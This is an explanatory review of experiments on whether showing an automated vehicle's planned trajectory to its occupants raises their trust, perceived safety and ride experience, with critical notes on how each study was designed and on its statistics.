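# How Showing an Automated Vehicle's Planned Path Affects User Trust

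## What is a planned trajectory, and why might seeing it change trust?

An automated vehicle's software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. To do this, it computes a planned trajectory, which is the set of positions and speeds the vehicle is to follow over the next few seconds, and updates it many times a second. Designers can hide this plan or show it to the people inside, for instance as a line on a screen or as a ribbon that seems to lie on the road ahead. Most of the controlled studies of that choice date from 2017 to 2023. They are based on the idea that people trust a vehicle more readily when they can tell what it is about to do.

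### From sensors to a trajectory

Suppose an automated car is driving at 36 km/h along a two-way street. Thirty metres ahead, a parked van blocks its lane, and another car is coming the other way. Only one car can pass the van at a time, so the automated car must either go first or wait.

An automated vehicle's software works in three stages. The first, perception, turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) describes a research vehicle that carried cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser light). A filter combined the readings to estimate where the surrounding vehicles were and how they were moving. The system also used a map and an estimate of the car's own motion.

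Prediction then estimates how that picture will change. In the same vehicle, a neural network produced six possible paths for each surrounding vehicle over the next three seconds, with a probability for each path and a measure of uncertainty along it. In the example, the oncoming car might hold its speed, brake to give way or turn off. The parked van gets a prediction too, since it could pull out. These forecasts are rough. Although the network had won a forecasting contest in 2019, its final predicted positions on that contest's data were off by about four metres on average.

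Planning is the last step. The planner that Colley and colleagues used first computes a rough trajectory from models of how drivers behave. It then adjusts the trajectory to make the ride as comfortable as possible, both lengthways and sideways, within the limits of safety and of what the vehicle can physically do. The output is a timed list. The table gives an invented example in which the planner replaces a plan to wait with a new plan one second later, once the oncoming car has turned into a side street.

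| Time from now | First plan: slow down behind the van | One second later: pass the van |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m ahead, 0 m sideways, 10 m/s | 0 m ahead, 0 m sideways, 8 m/s |
| 1 s | 9 m ahead, 0 m sideways, 8 m/s | 8 m ahead, 0.4 m sideways, 8 m/s |
| 2 s | 16 m ahead, 0 m sideways, 6 m/s | 16 m ahead, 1.5 m sideways, 8 m/s |
| 3 s | 21 m ahead, 0 m sideways, 4 m/s | 24 m ahead, 2 m sideways, 8 m/s |

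The times in a planned trajectory matter as much as the places. Passing a van now and waiting before passing it can follow exactly the same curve, so a plain line on the road would look the same for both. A display has to convey speed for the viewer to distinguish them. In their simulated drive, Colley and colleagues made the line longer when the vehicle was going faster.

The trajectory is also distinct from the route and the manoeuvre. A route is the sequence of roads to a destination. *User trust here and now but not necessarily there and then* (Ekman, 2023) takes its definition of the "dynamic driving task" from the SAE standard on driving automation, and that definition excludes strategic choices such as the destination. A manoeuvre is a discrete action such as a stop, a turn or an overtake, and many slightly different trajectories can carry out the same manoeuvre. A passenger may know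 the route and still not know whether the car is about to pull out in front of oncoming traffic.

Even without a display, that passenger gets some clues. If the car eases off early, it is probably going to wait. In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Ekman (2020) took participants through seven everyday traffic situations in a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automation. The driving style affected their trust, mainly by changing how well they could predict what the vehicle would do next. So a displayed plan adds at most a little warning before the passenger can feel the motion, and detail that the motion leaves unclear.

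### What the person inside has to do

How useful that warning is depends on the person's job. The SAE scale runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, with full automation everywhere. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human driver must supervise at all times, as *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* stresses. Before their car swings out around the van, the driver needs to know whether the system has registered the oncoming car. At level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is engaged, but the person must be ready for a takeover, the transfer of driving from the automation to the person. At level 4 the person is a passenger, as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its designers specified. In shared control, where person and automation both influence the vehicle's motion, the person also has to act on the plan.

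Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) argue in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* that users need information to drive safely when a vehicle hands control back during a journey. At level 5, such information may have no bearing on safety, and its purpose is comfort and trust. The same planned path shown on a windscreen can therefore help a supervisor stay safe and reassure a passenger, so a good result with passengers is weak evidence about supervisors.

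### Trust and the terms around it

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone riding past the van meets these conditions because they want to arrive unhurt, cannot be sure they will, and have left the driving to the car.

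Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, such as leaving the system in control or braking. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to action. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own driving all affect this process. A driver who trusts the car may still take over because waiting behind a van is tedious, while one who distrusts it may do nothing because there is no time to act.

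Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Trust that falls short leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See add that good trust should be specific, rising and falling with the system's capability from moment to moment and function to function. A plan that refreshes continually seems well suited to this, because it could let a person relax on an open road and grow wary beside the van.

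In *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) show why "more trust" is a poor target. They asked three engineers how reliably their automated Renault Twizy would handle nine urban situations. Then 62 people experienced the same situations in a driving simulator and rated how sure they were that the vehicle would cope. Their trust was significantly lower than the engineers' ratings in three situations, significantly higher in two, and not significantly different in four. Three engineers' opinions of an unfinished vehicle are a weak basis for judging how much trust it deserves, but if they were about right, a display that raised everyone's trust in every situation would have helped in three and done harm in two.

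Transparency is how far a user can see what the system detects, predicts and plans to do. Colley and colleagues follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. At the van, this means noticing the oncoming car, understanding that only one car fits through, and anticipating which will go first. Acceptance is willingness to use a system, and researchers usually measure it with ratings of usefulness, satisfaction or intention to use.

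### Which grounds for trust a displayed plan could affect

Lee and See identify three bases for people's trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why it was built and whether the person is using it as the designers intended.

A displayed plan bears most directly on process, because it shows an intermediate product of the algorithm that the user would otherwise have to infer. If the line bends around the van, the system has taken the van into account. But the line does not show why the planner chose that path. A line that stops short of the van should reassure the user only if the planner is giving way to the oncoming car, yet it would look the same if the planner had misclassified the van as the end of a traffic queue.

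The displayed path affects trust in the car's performance less directly. It doesn't improve the driving, but it lets the user compare the car's planned path with the one it took. After a few dozen matches, the user has some evidence that the car is consistent. But Lee and See expect trust to suffer when what people infer about automation conflicts with what they observe, so a car that shows one path and takes another may well be trusted less than one that shows no path.

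Showing the planned path can do little to change trust based on purpose, because a line on the road carries little information about the motives of the company that made the car. It may still have a small indirect effect. Participants in Ekman's 2020 thesis judged the vehicle's benevolence by how respectful its driving seemed, and a plan that visibly leaves a cyclist plenty of room might encourage the same judgement.

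### The proposed chain, and a survey that fits it

Together, these ideas form a causal chain in which the user sees the plan, anticipates the vehicle's motion, finds the system predictable, comes to trust it, and so becomes willing to use it.

Each link can fail. The user may not look at the display, or may misread it. One participant in Colley and colleagues' simulation study said that a pair of transparent lines meant to mark the vehicle's edges was easy to mistake for headlights. The user may also anticipate too few manoeuvres correctly to find the system predictable. The link from predictability to trust is probably the weakest, because a driver can be predictably bad. If the plan shows the car squeezing past the van into a gap that the passenger thinks is too small, trust falls even though the display has worked as intended. That loss of trust is appropriate if the gap really is too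 small. At the last link, people can trust a system but still not want it, because of its price or because they like driving.

The best-known survey evidence for the later part of the chain comes from Choi and Ji (2015), who questioned 552 drivers. They analysed the answers with partial least squares, a method that estimates how strongly ratings are related along paths the researchers specified in advance. Higher trust was associated with system transparency, technical competence and "situation management". Tekkesinoglu and colleagues explain technical competence as the belief that the vehicle will perform reliably, and situation management as the belief that one can regain control or reach a human operator when necessary. Trust was also associated with lower perceived risk, and trust and perceived usefulness were major determinants of intention to use an autonomous vehicle.

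This agrees with the chain but cannot establish it, because the study did not give some drivers a transparent vehicle and the rest an opaque one. People who already trust the technology may assume that it is easy to understand, in which case trust would raise perceived transparency rather than the reverse. General enthusiasm for gadgets would raise the ratings of transparency, trust and intention together, as would a habit of choosing the high end of every scale. The method cannot rule out these explanations because it takes the direction of each effect from the researchers' theory. The survey also treats transparency as a broad quality of the whole system, so even a sound causal result would not show whether the planned path is the part that matters.

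### Other reasons why trust might rise

Experiments address much of this by randomly assigning people to a ride with the plan displayed or to a baseline, the same ride without it. Researchers can then attribute a difference in trust to the display, though it is harder to tell which feature of the display produced it.

Seeing the planned path may raise trust because the display is new, and a ten-minute study is too short to show whether that effect fades. People may also like attractive graphics and extend that liking to the car. Colley and colleagues cite an earlier study by Frison and colleagues, which found that user experience influences trust. Participants may also guess the hypothesis and answer to match it. This is easiest when each participant rides both with and without the display and can see what has changed. Colley and colleagues prevented that comparison by showing each participant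 only one video, although their instructions still explained what the lines meant.

Familiarity alone may also raise trust. Walker and colleagues measured general trust before and after their simulator session, and it rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale. A displayed plan can't explain the rise, because the dashboard showed only speed and a rev counter. The vehicle's skill in difficult situations can't explain it either, because the researchers paused each scenario just before the vehicle had to respond. They had also told participants that the study was about trust. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether participants grew used to the simulator or wanted to please the researchers. A study that measures trust only before and after a ride with a new display could therefore mistake a similar rise for an effect of the display.

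A display might also calm people without helping them predict what the vehicle will do. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) points out that anxiety can lower trust in an automated vehicle regardless of how well it performs. Any sign that the system is working could reassure a nervous passenger.

These accounts make different predictions, so they can be tested. A novelty effect should fade over repeated rides. If the graphics are the cause, an equally attractive display that doesn't show the plan should raise trust just as much. If the chain is right, people who see the plan should be better at predicting what the car will do next, trust should rise most among those whose predictions improve most, and trust should drop when the plan is visibly poor.

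### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires, and two are especially common. The psychologist Moritz Körber's scale, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has 19 items covering reliability, understanding and predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, general propensity to trust, and trust itself. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD) has six items about a particular event. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* (Holthausen, 2020) reports a first validation study, which found that situational trust was separable from general trust in automation and that scores differed between videos with and without near failures.

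| Scale | Sample item | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Körber | "It is difficult to identify what the system will do next" (reverse-scored) | Predictability |
| Körber | "The system works reliably" | Performance |
| Körber | "The developers take my well-being seriously" | Purpose |
| Körber | "I can rely on the system" | Trust itself |
| STS-AD | "I would have performed better than the AV in this situation" (reverse-scored) | Trust in one event |
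| STS-AD | "The AV reacted appropriately to the environment" | Trust in one event |

A planned path on the windscreen tells people what the system will do next, so seeing it should almost automatically make them disagree more strongly with the first item in the table. A better score on that item confirms that people understood the display, but evidence about trust has to come from other items. Colley and colleagues reported understanding (four statements) and trust (two statements) separately, for this reason or a similar one.

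The scales have known weaknesses. The HRI Scale Database's expert reviewers gave Körber's a rating of 62%, objecting, among other things, that its items do not capture trust as Körber defines it, a willingness to be vulnerable, and that two items were added after the analysis was complete. They also criticized a 12-item scale from 2000 by Jian and colleagues, a modified version of which Walker and colleagues used. The database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) calls that scale's factor analysis non-standard. Researchers also use the same scale to measure different things. Colley and colleagues used parts of Körber's to ask about the vehicle in the video, whereas *Under pressure*, a simulator study of a ransomware attack on an automated car, used the whole scale to measure people's general disposition to trust. Scores from two such studies are not necessarily comparable, even though the questionnaire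 has the same name.

A questionnaire at the end of a ride also doesn't separate the good moments from the bad. *How Can I Trust You?* therefore had drivers answer a single spoken question, how much they trusted the system at that moment, eight times in each drive. None of these methods records reliance, so researchers have to measure it by watching what people do. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) counted how often participants agreed or disagreed with the vehicle's decisions while its accuracy varied between 70% and 95%. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) lists the time a driver waits before taking over among its behavioural measures.

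## What happens to users when the vehicle hides its plan?

In most experiments, people who ride without a display trust the vehicle less, or enjoy the ride less, than people who can see what it intends to do. This doesn't necessarily mean they distrust the vehicle. Someone might rate their trust at 5 out of 7 without a display and 6 with one. The experiments give fairly good evidence that, in simulators, riding without a display is worse than riding with one. They give much weaker evidence that passengers without a display distrust the vehicle, feel unsafe or dislike the experience. Nearly all the experiments also hid other information along with the plan.

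### Trust is lower without a display

Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, found some of the largest differences. Each of their 20 participants took five virtual-reality rides, of about three minutes each, in a car that drove itself through a town. On every ride a child, a dog and a person with a visual impairment crossed the road unexpectedly, and the car braked for them. One ride had no display. The other four each had a different display of what the car was doing and why:

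- A head-up display showed a warning triangle and a short text, such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street".
- An augmented-reality windshield circled the person or animal in turquoise, with the same kind of text next to it.
- A "priority" display coloured nearby people and vehicles according to how much attention the car was giving them, and added the text in an emergency.
- A strip of lights below the windows lit up in the direction of the hazard and flashed to signal braking.

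On a seven-point scale, average trust was 3.80 without a display and between 5.41 and 5.69 with one. Perceived safety was 4.34 without a display and between 5.76 and 6.21 with one. When asked whether they would rather have taken control themselves (1) or left it to the car (7), participants averaged 3.25 without a display and between 4.65 and 5.15 with one. The displays did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three measures.

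The car drove identically on all five rides, yet participants rated its braking and acceleration at 4.05 out of 6 without a display and 5.00 with the augmented-reality windshield. They also thought its developers were less trustworthy when there was no display. Colley and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature spreads to others. This effect may have inflated the trust ratings too. People may therefore underrate how well a car drives when it has no display. The car always detected hazards from 17 metres away, but participants guessed 4.5 metres without a display and between 7 and 9.5 metres with one.

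The procedure probably widened the gap. The researchers told participants that they would see and judge different ways of visualising critical situations, and before the ride without a display they announced that it would have none. Participants therefore knew what they were missing. One called the system without a display bad because it gave no information, adding "I expect this from a car that drives itself!" A passenger who had never seen such a display might not have minded its absence.

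Ma, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user*, avoided this problem by giving each person only one version. Their 30 participants sat in a stationary Nissan van and watched ten two-minute dashcam videos of ordinary British driving, imagining that the vehicle was driving itself. Ten people had no display, and another ten had a tablet in place of the instrument panel, showing traffic signs and diagrams of what the vehicle detected, such as a car parked in its lane. For the last ten, the tablet also showed the vehicle's next action, such as changing lane.

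After each video, participants answered 20 questions about trust and their willingness to use the vehicle, each on a seven-point scale, for a total between 20 and 140. The average was 91.3 without a display, 91.7 when the display showed signs and detected objects, and 104.7 when it also showed the vehicle's next action. The full display raised the average by about 13 points, or two thirds of a point per question. Some questions were about the level of feedback itself, which probably favoured the groups that received feedback.

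Ma and colleagues report that the full display scored higher than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001), but this result doesn't support a conclusion about people in general. Their test statistics exactly match those from comparing one group's ten video totals with another's. Within a group, each total adds up the answers of the same ten people, so two or three unusually trusting participants could have raised all ten totals. The averages still suggest relative harm, but the p-value can't be used to judge whether another 30 people would show it.

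In the same data, average trust in the group with no display rose almost 10 points in about 20 minutes of driving, from 85.5 after the first video to 95.2 after the last. The group with the full display started higher and gained 7 points, so the gap narrowed only slightly. Everyone watched the videos in the same order, so trust may have risen simply because the later drives were more reassuring.

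A plainer display also seems to help. In *Increasing User Experience and Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Löcken, Frison and colleagues (2020) took 18 people on a fully automated simulator drive through a German town, with a virtual light bar along the bottom of the screens. One version lit up where the car had detected a possible conflict with a pedestrian, a cyclist or another car. A second version also marked the car's future trajectory. Trust and every measure of user experience were significantly higher with the second version than with no light bar. Results for the two versions hardly differed, so it is unclear how much the trajectory contributed.

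Other researchers have reported gains in trust from different graphics. Wintersberger and colleagues (2018) highlighted vehicles hidden in fog, and von Sawitzky and colleagues (2019) drew the car's route on the road. Colley and colleagues reviewed earlier displays for automated driving and found that every publication claimed some increase in trust, but that the scenarios and the information shown varied too much to compare the results. They also cite an exception from their own group, an online video study in which highlighting every object the car had detected made no significant difference to trust. That display showed what the car perceived, as did the one that failed to raise trust in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

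### The ride is less enjoyable and feels less controllable

Hiding the plan could harm users' experience as well as their trust. Schneider, Ghellal and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the User Experience in Autonomous Driving through different Feedback Modalities*, asked whether passengers have a better experience when a vehicle communicates what it has noticed and what it will do. They used a short questionnaire in which people rate a product between pairs of words such as "boring" and "exciting". Scores run from −3 to 3, and those between −0.8 and 0.8 count as neutral.

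The 22 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in a driverless shuttle at about 30 km/h. The shuttle waited for oncoming traffic before passing a construction site, braked early for an oncoming car that was overtaking, and made emergency stops for a dog and for an overtaking car that was far too close. Each participant went through all four situations first without feedback and then with five kinds of feedback, in varying order. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (2025), adds the ratings of control and understanding from the same experiment.

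| Feedback | What it conveyed | Experience (−3 to 3) | Feeling of control (1 to 5) | Understanding of the shuttle's actions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 1.09 | 3.55 |
| Coloured lights | Side of the obstacle, and whether the shuttle would brake | 1.34 | 2.23 | 3.50 |
| Miniature view on a screen | Detected objects and the route | 1.38 | 1.91 | 3.23 |
| Sounds | Driving on, reacting, or danger | 0.42 | 1.64 | 3.23 |
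| Seat vibration | An early or a sudden reaction | 0.32 | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Text | The cause, such as "construction site" | 0.22 | 1.41 | 3.68 |

Only the lights and the miniature view raised the experience from neutral to positive. No kind of feedback significantly improved understanding. Schneider suggests this may be because it was already obvious why the shuttle was braking. Compared with no feedback, the vibration made understanding significantly worse and the ride more nerve-racking. Four people said it made them feel they had to act when they couldn't.

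The comparison with the silent ride also has a flaw. Participants rated the feedback after rides that had it, but after the silent ride the researchers told them to rate the shuttle's driving as though it were the feedback. The scores of 0.07 and 1.38 therefore measure different things, and the gap between them partly reflects how people feel about a screen compared with a shuttle's driving.

The other 2021 study, *Explain Yourself!*, which Schneider's thesis reports in full, is more relevant because its display included the planned path. Forty people sat in a mock-up of a van and watched a film of an almost nine-minute drive through Stuttgart. The lane ahead ended at a construction site, a delivery driver stepped out from behind a truck, and the vehicle had to reverse to let another car park. Half the participants saw only the film. For the other half, a teal line on the road marked the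 vehicle's trajectory and shortened when something blocked the way. They also saw coloured outlines around the relevant road users, text about the route and speed, and warning lights beside the windscreen.

The group without the display rated the experience at −1.00 (negative), and the group with it at −0.17 (neutral). The feeling of control averaged 2.70 out of 7 without the display and 3.70 with it, although nobody in either group could control anything. A combined score for understanding and ease of use was 5.15 out of 7 without the display and 5.82 with it. The safety ratings were practically the same, at 5.23 and 5.45.

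In interviews, 13 of the 20 people without the display said that the vehicle's reactions were sometimes unclear, compared with 7 of the 20 who had it. Nine found the drive boring, compared with three. But people without the display were less likely to notice that the vehicle was slow to detect situations, or at least appeared to be. Only two of them complained about this, compared with 12 of those who had the display. Without the display, the usual complaint was that the vehicle drove cautiously and slowly.

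Both groups then tried a phone app that replayed the trip and explained each manoeuvre. The group that had seen only the film now rated the experience at −0.08, about the same as the group that had watched with the display. An explanation after the ride can't have made the ride less puzzling or dull, so the second rating must reflect something else, such as interest in the app or relief at finally getting an answer. The live display may have benefited from the same thing. If so, people disliked never learning why the vehicle did what it did, and the timing of the explanation matters less than one might expect.

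The group without the display also had more women, 10 of 20 compared with four of 20 in the group with it. Participants were in their mid-twenties on average, and some worked for a German carmaker. With groups this small, a one-point difference in the feeling of control could be partly due to who was in each group.

### Do people intervene more?

Colley, Ma and Schneider asked people how they felt about vehicles they could not control, whereas Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Transparency*, gave participants a brake pedal. Twenty-nine people took three simulated drives of about three minutes in an automated car. Twice on each drive, the car in front slowed suddenly or a pedestrian stepped out unexpectedly. On one drive, the car gave no information. On another, a screen in the centre console showed speed and navigation. On the third, the "enhanced" condition, a dashed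 blue line on the windscreen marked the next ten metres of the planned path, and the screen added camera views, laser-scanner images and the car's labelling of the scene.

The study found no good evidence that hiding the plan makes people take control. More than half the participants never touched the brake. About 38% braked at least once when they had no information, the same share as with the standard screen, and about 28% did so with the enhanced display. In a group of 29, this is the difference between eleven people and eight, and the number of interventions did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.353). A study this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

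Participants rated the drive without information poorly, but it is hard to tell which display they liked best because Li and colleagues report conflicting results. In the results section, average usefulness on a five-point scale is 3.1 with no information, 4.3 with the standard screen and 3.6 with the enhanced display. In the abstract and the discussion, however, the enhanced display is rated highest. Li and colleagues also report in the abstract that the enhanced display increased usefulness by 28.5%, but a rise from 3.1 to 3.6 is 16%. Swapped labels for the two displays wouldn't explain the 28.5% either, because the rise would then be 39%.

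The eye-tracking results have a similar problem. Participants' pupils, which can widen with mental effort, were widest with the standard screen according to the results section, but widest with no information according to one passage of the discussion. Li and colleagues also argue that people without information had mentally withdrawn from the drive, because their eyes moved around less than with the standard screen. A simpler explanation is that they had less to look at. The study still shows that people found a car less useful when it gave them no information than when it had the standard screen, but we can learn little from this about showing the planned path.

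### Worse than with a display, or simply bad?

The averages without a display can also be set against the middle of each scale, which is a crude test of absolute harm.

| Study | Measure | Middle of scale | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues | Trust (1 to 7) | 4 | 3.80 | 5.41 to 5.69 |
| Colley and colleagues | Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4 | 4.34 | 5.76 to 6.21 |
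| Colley and colleagues | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 0 | −0.53 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | Trust (20 to 140) | 80 | 91.3 | 91.7 or 104.7 |
| Schneider and colleagues, shuttle | Experience (−3 to 3) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 to 1.38 |
| Schneider, Stuttgart film | Experience (−3 to 3) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.17 |
| Schneider, Stuttgart film | Safety (1 to 7) | 4 | 5.23 | 5.45 |
| Schneider, Stuttgart film | Control (1 to 7) | 4 | 2.70 | 3.70 |
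| Li and colleagues | Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3 | 3.1 | 4.3 or 3.6 |

Trust without a display was near the middle of the scale or above it, and people felt fairly safe. In a third experiment in Schneider's thesis, 42 people watched a film of a motorway drive with no added graphics, and their average safety ratings were between "moderately secure" and "secure". On this evidence, people feel lukewarm about a vehicle that hides its plan, but not frightened.

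The clearest negative result is the experience score from the Stuttgart film, but the film itself may have lowered the score more than the missing plan did. The lowest-rated word pair was "boring" and "interesting", and people who had the display also scored the ride slightly below zero. When Schneider and colleagues asked the same questions of people on the virtual-reality shuttle without feedback, the score was neutral. Passengers gave low ratings of control with and without displays, which is reasonable when they have no controls.

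Nobody has shown that the middle of these scales separates acceptable rides from bad ones, and the safety ratings are especially doubtful. Schneider points out that people watching a recording face no real danger, so they would probably feel safe whatever the display showed. Absolute harm could well be greater on a real road, and a robotaxi study in which researchers covered the screen gives more direct evidence on that.

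### Is the harm greatest when something unexpected happens?

On a clear road a passenger can guess the car's plan, so hiding it should have little effect. When the car brakes hard for no visible reason, the passenger needs an explanation. Colley and colleagues cite interviews with 56 people in which those who trusted the car least in a given situation wanted the most feedback. They also cite a study in which 26 people thought aloud about 17 puzzling situations, in most of which the car behaved unexpectedly, such as by stopping abruptly or changing lanes unnecessarily.

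Brandt (2024), in *Transparent internal human machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, describes a case where passengers' need for information may be particularly strong. When an automated shuttle gets into difficulty, a remote operator can help, but passengers have no driver on board to watch or ask, as they would on an ordinary bus. If the shuttle makes an emergency stop, a display may be their only way to find out why.

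None of the experiments tests the idea directly. Every ride in Colley and colleagues' study contained emergencies, and participants filled in the questionnaires only after all three. The shuttle study covered four manoeuvres, some gentle and some sudden, but collected one set of ratings for all of them. Its participants preferred lights or the miniature view when the shuttle reacted early, and sounds or lights when it had to brake suddenly. These preferences show which feedback they wanted, but not how much they would have missed it.

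A rough comparison between studies fits the idea that a display affects trust more when rides include emergencies. Colley and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both based their trust questionnaires on the scale by Jian and colleagues. A display raised trust by 1.6 to 1.9 points per question on the rides with emergencies and by about 0.7 points on the ordinary drives. But Colley and colleagues compared rides taken by the same people, while Ma and colleagues compared separate groups, and this difference in design could produce the gap even if emergencies had no effect.

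The effect also appeared in ordinary driving. In Ma and colleagues' data, the full display had an advantage of 10.6 to 17.1 points per person over no display in all ten videos. The advantage was greatest in moderate motorway traffic. It was 12.2 points, slightly below the average, on residential streets with blind corners, although one might expect people to be most anxious about the vehicle's next move there. If surprise fully explained the effect, the gap should have nearly disappeared on the easy drives.

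It probably also matters whether the unexpected event is a hazard that the vehicle handles well or a mistake of its own. With a hazard, a display can reassure passengers by showing that the vehicle has detected, for example, a child in the road. Schneider, Hois and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t fail me! The Level 5 Autonomous Driving Information Dilemma*, studied failures that were inconvenient but not dangerous, with 113 participants online and eight in a simulator. In his thesis, Schneider concludes from this experiment that transparency has limits in such situations and that other approaches are needed. However, Colley and colleagues cite work by Kraus and colleagues in which high transparency prevented trust from falling after a malfunction. Transparency about a fault can evidently help, but a passenger stuck in a stationary shuttle may care more about when it will move again than about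 what it has detected.

### What else was missing

Removing the display in these experiments removed much more than the plan. In Colley and colleagues' study, participants without the display lost the announcement that the car was braking, the reason for braking, and the evidence that the car had detected the hazard. Those who watched the Stuttgart film without the display lost the outlines, the lights, and the text about route and speed as well as the trajectory line. Li and colleagues' enhanced condition showed the planned path along with a screen full of sensor images. The best-rated display in the shuttle study showed detected objects and the route, but so little of the vehicle's intentions that six of the 22 participants asked for them.

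So a poor rating for a ride without a display could mean that people missed the plan, the reasons for it, or just some indication that the vehicle was working. Ma and colleagues come closest to separating these explanations. In their study, showing signs and detected objects added almost nothing to trust, and the gain appeared only when the display also showed what the vehicle would do. But no group saw only the vehicle's next action, a condition Ma and colleagues recommend testing.

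## Is it the planned path that raises trust, or any added information?

When a display shows the planned path together with detected objects, speed and text, a gain in trust doesn't show how much the path contributed. If trust rises by half a point, the path may have produced the whole gain or none of it. The path may even have raised trust by a full point while clutter from the other items lowered it by half a point.

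In a factorial experiment, researchers show or hide each item independently. With the planned path and one other item, one group sees neither, one sees only the path, one sees only the other item, and one sees both. Researchers can then compare everyone who saw the path with everyone who did not. About half the people on each side also saw the other item, so its effect largely cancels out. Researchers can also check for an interaction, where one item has a different effect when the other is present.

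### Separating the car's own path from other lines

In the second study of their 2023 paper, Colley and colleagues showed each of 238 people one video, almost seven minutes long, of a real drive that included roundabouts and an intersection. Each person's version showed the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both, or neither.

| | Other vehicles' paths hidden | Other vehicles' paths shown |
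|---|---|---|
| Own path hidden | 54 people | 61 people |
| Own path shown | 62 people | 61 people |

The car's planned path and the other vehicles' paths both appeared as lines on the road, shaded from blue where the software was certain to red where it was not. This similarity makes the other vehicles' paths a good control. If people trust a car more because its display looks clever, or because any sign of working software reassures them, both kinds of line should raise trust about equally.

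Average trust, measured with Körber's two trust statements, was 3.71 out of 5 among people who saw the car's own path and 3.41 among those who did not. This difference is equivalent to three in ten people rating both statements one point higher.

The difference of 0.30 should be judged against how much people's ratings vary anyway, which the standard deviation measures. The standard deviation was 0.91 with the path and 1.00 without it, or about 0.95 for the two groups combined. Dividing 0.30 by 0.95 gives a standardised difference of about 0.3, which researchers usually call small. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, the two curves share about 88% of their area, and a random person who saw the path would be more trusting than a random person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the path made no difference. With this many participants, the true standardised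 difference could plausibly be as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.57.

Showing the predicted paths of other vehicles had no significant effect on trust. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any added graphics raise trust, because Colley and colleagues don't report average trust for people who did and did not see those paths. Readers therefore can't check whether showing the car's own path raised trust more, or whether it had a similar effect that happened to reach statistical significance.

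### How firm is the result?

Trust did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.09). Colley and colleagues report a gain only when comparing everyone who saw the path with everyone who did not (p = 0.004). The two results are compatible because the four-group test covers every possible pattern of differences, which makes it less sensitive to any one of them. The study was designed to make the comparison by path.

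The p-value of 0.004 is doubtful, though. With 238 people in four groups, the test should have 234 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of people minus the number of groups), as the study's other tests of this type do, but Colley and colleagues report 152 for trust. An ordinary t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.02. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the study had 16 outcomes and Colley and colleagues did not correct for their number, so one false positive would be unsurprising even if the path had no effect.

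They also recruited 362 people and excluded 124, about a third, for failing attention checks. The group that saw no lines ended up the smallest. This may be chance, but if the film without lines made people more likely to stop paying attention, those who remained in that group would be unusually patient, and perhaps also unusual in how they trust machines.

### Did trust rise because the car became easier to predict?

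Showing the path made it slightly clearer what the car would do next. Participants rated this clarity 5.10 out of 7 with the path and 4.90 without it (p = 0.019), a standardised difference of only 0.13. One person who did not see the path complained of "Not knowing where the vehicle is going and me worried the whole time".

The car's own path and the predicted paths of other vehicles also interacted in their effect on clarity, which was markedly lower only in the group that saw no lines. The predicted paths of other vehicles therefore seem to have helped people anticipate the car's next action even when its own path was hidden. For example, a viewer who sees that an oncoming car is predicted to turn off can guess that their own car will go. If clarity produced trust, these lines should have raised trust too, but they did not do so significantly.

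Showing the car's own path also did not raise scores on Körber's items about understanding and predictability, although a displayed plan should do so almost automatically. The experiment therefore provides fair evidence that the path raised trust, but rather weak evidence that it did so by making the car predictable.

Showing the other vehicles' paths did improve people's opinion of how the car drove. Participants rated its braking and acceleration at 5.67 out of 7 with those lines and 5.24 without them, and its steering at 5.93 with them and 5.51 without. However, Colley and colleagues had driven the car by hand during filming, to save computing power for the recording, and calculated the plan afterwards. The line therefore showed what the planner would have done, not what the human driver in the film did. They consider the mismatch minor, and no participant mentioned it.

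In Colley and colleagues' study, the differences in perceived safety fell just short of significance, and the one closest to significance was for showing the car's own path. These results don't support the abstract's claim that showing the predicted paths of other vehicles improved perceived safety.

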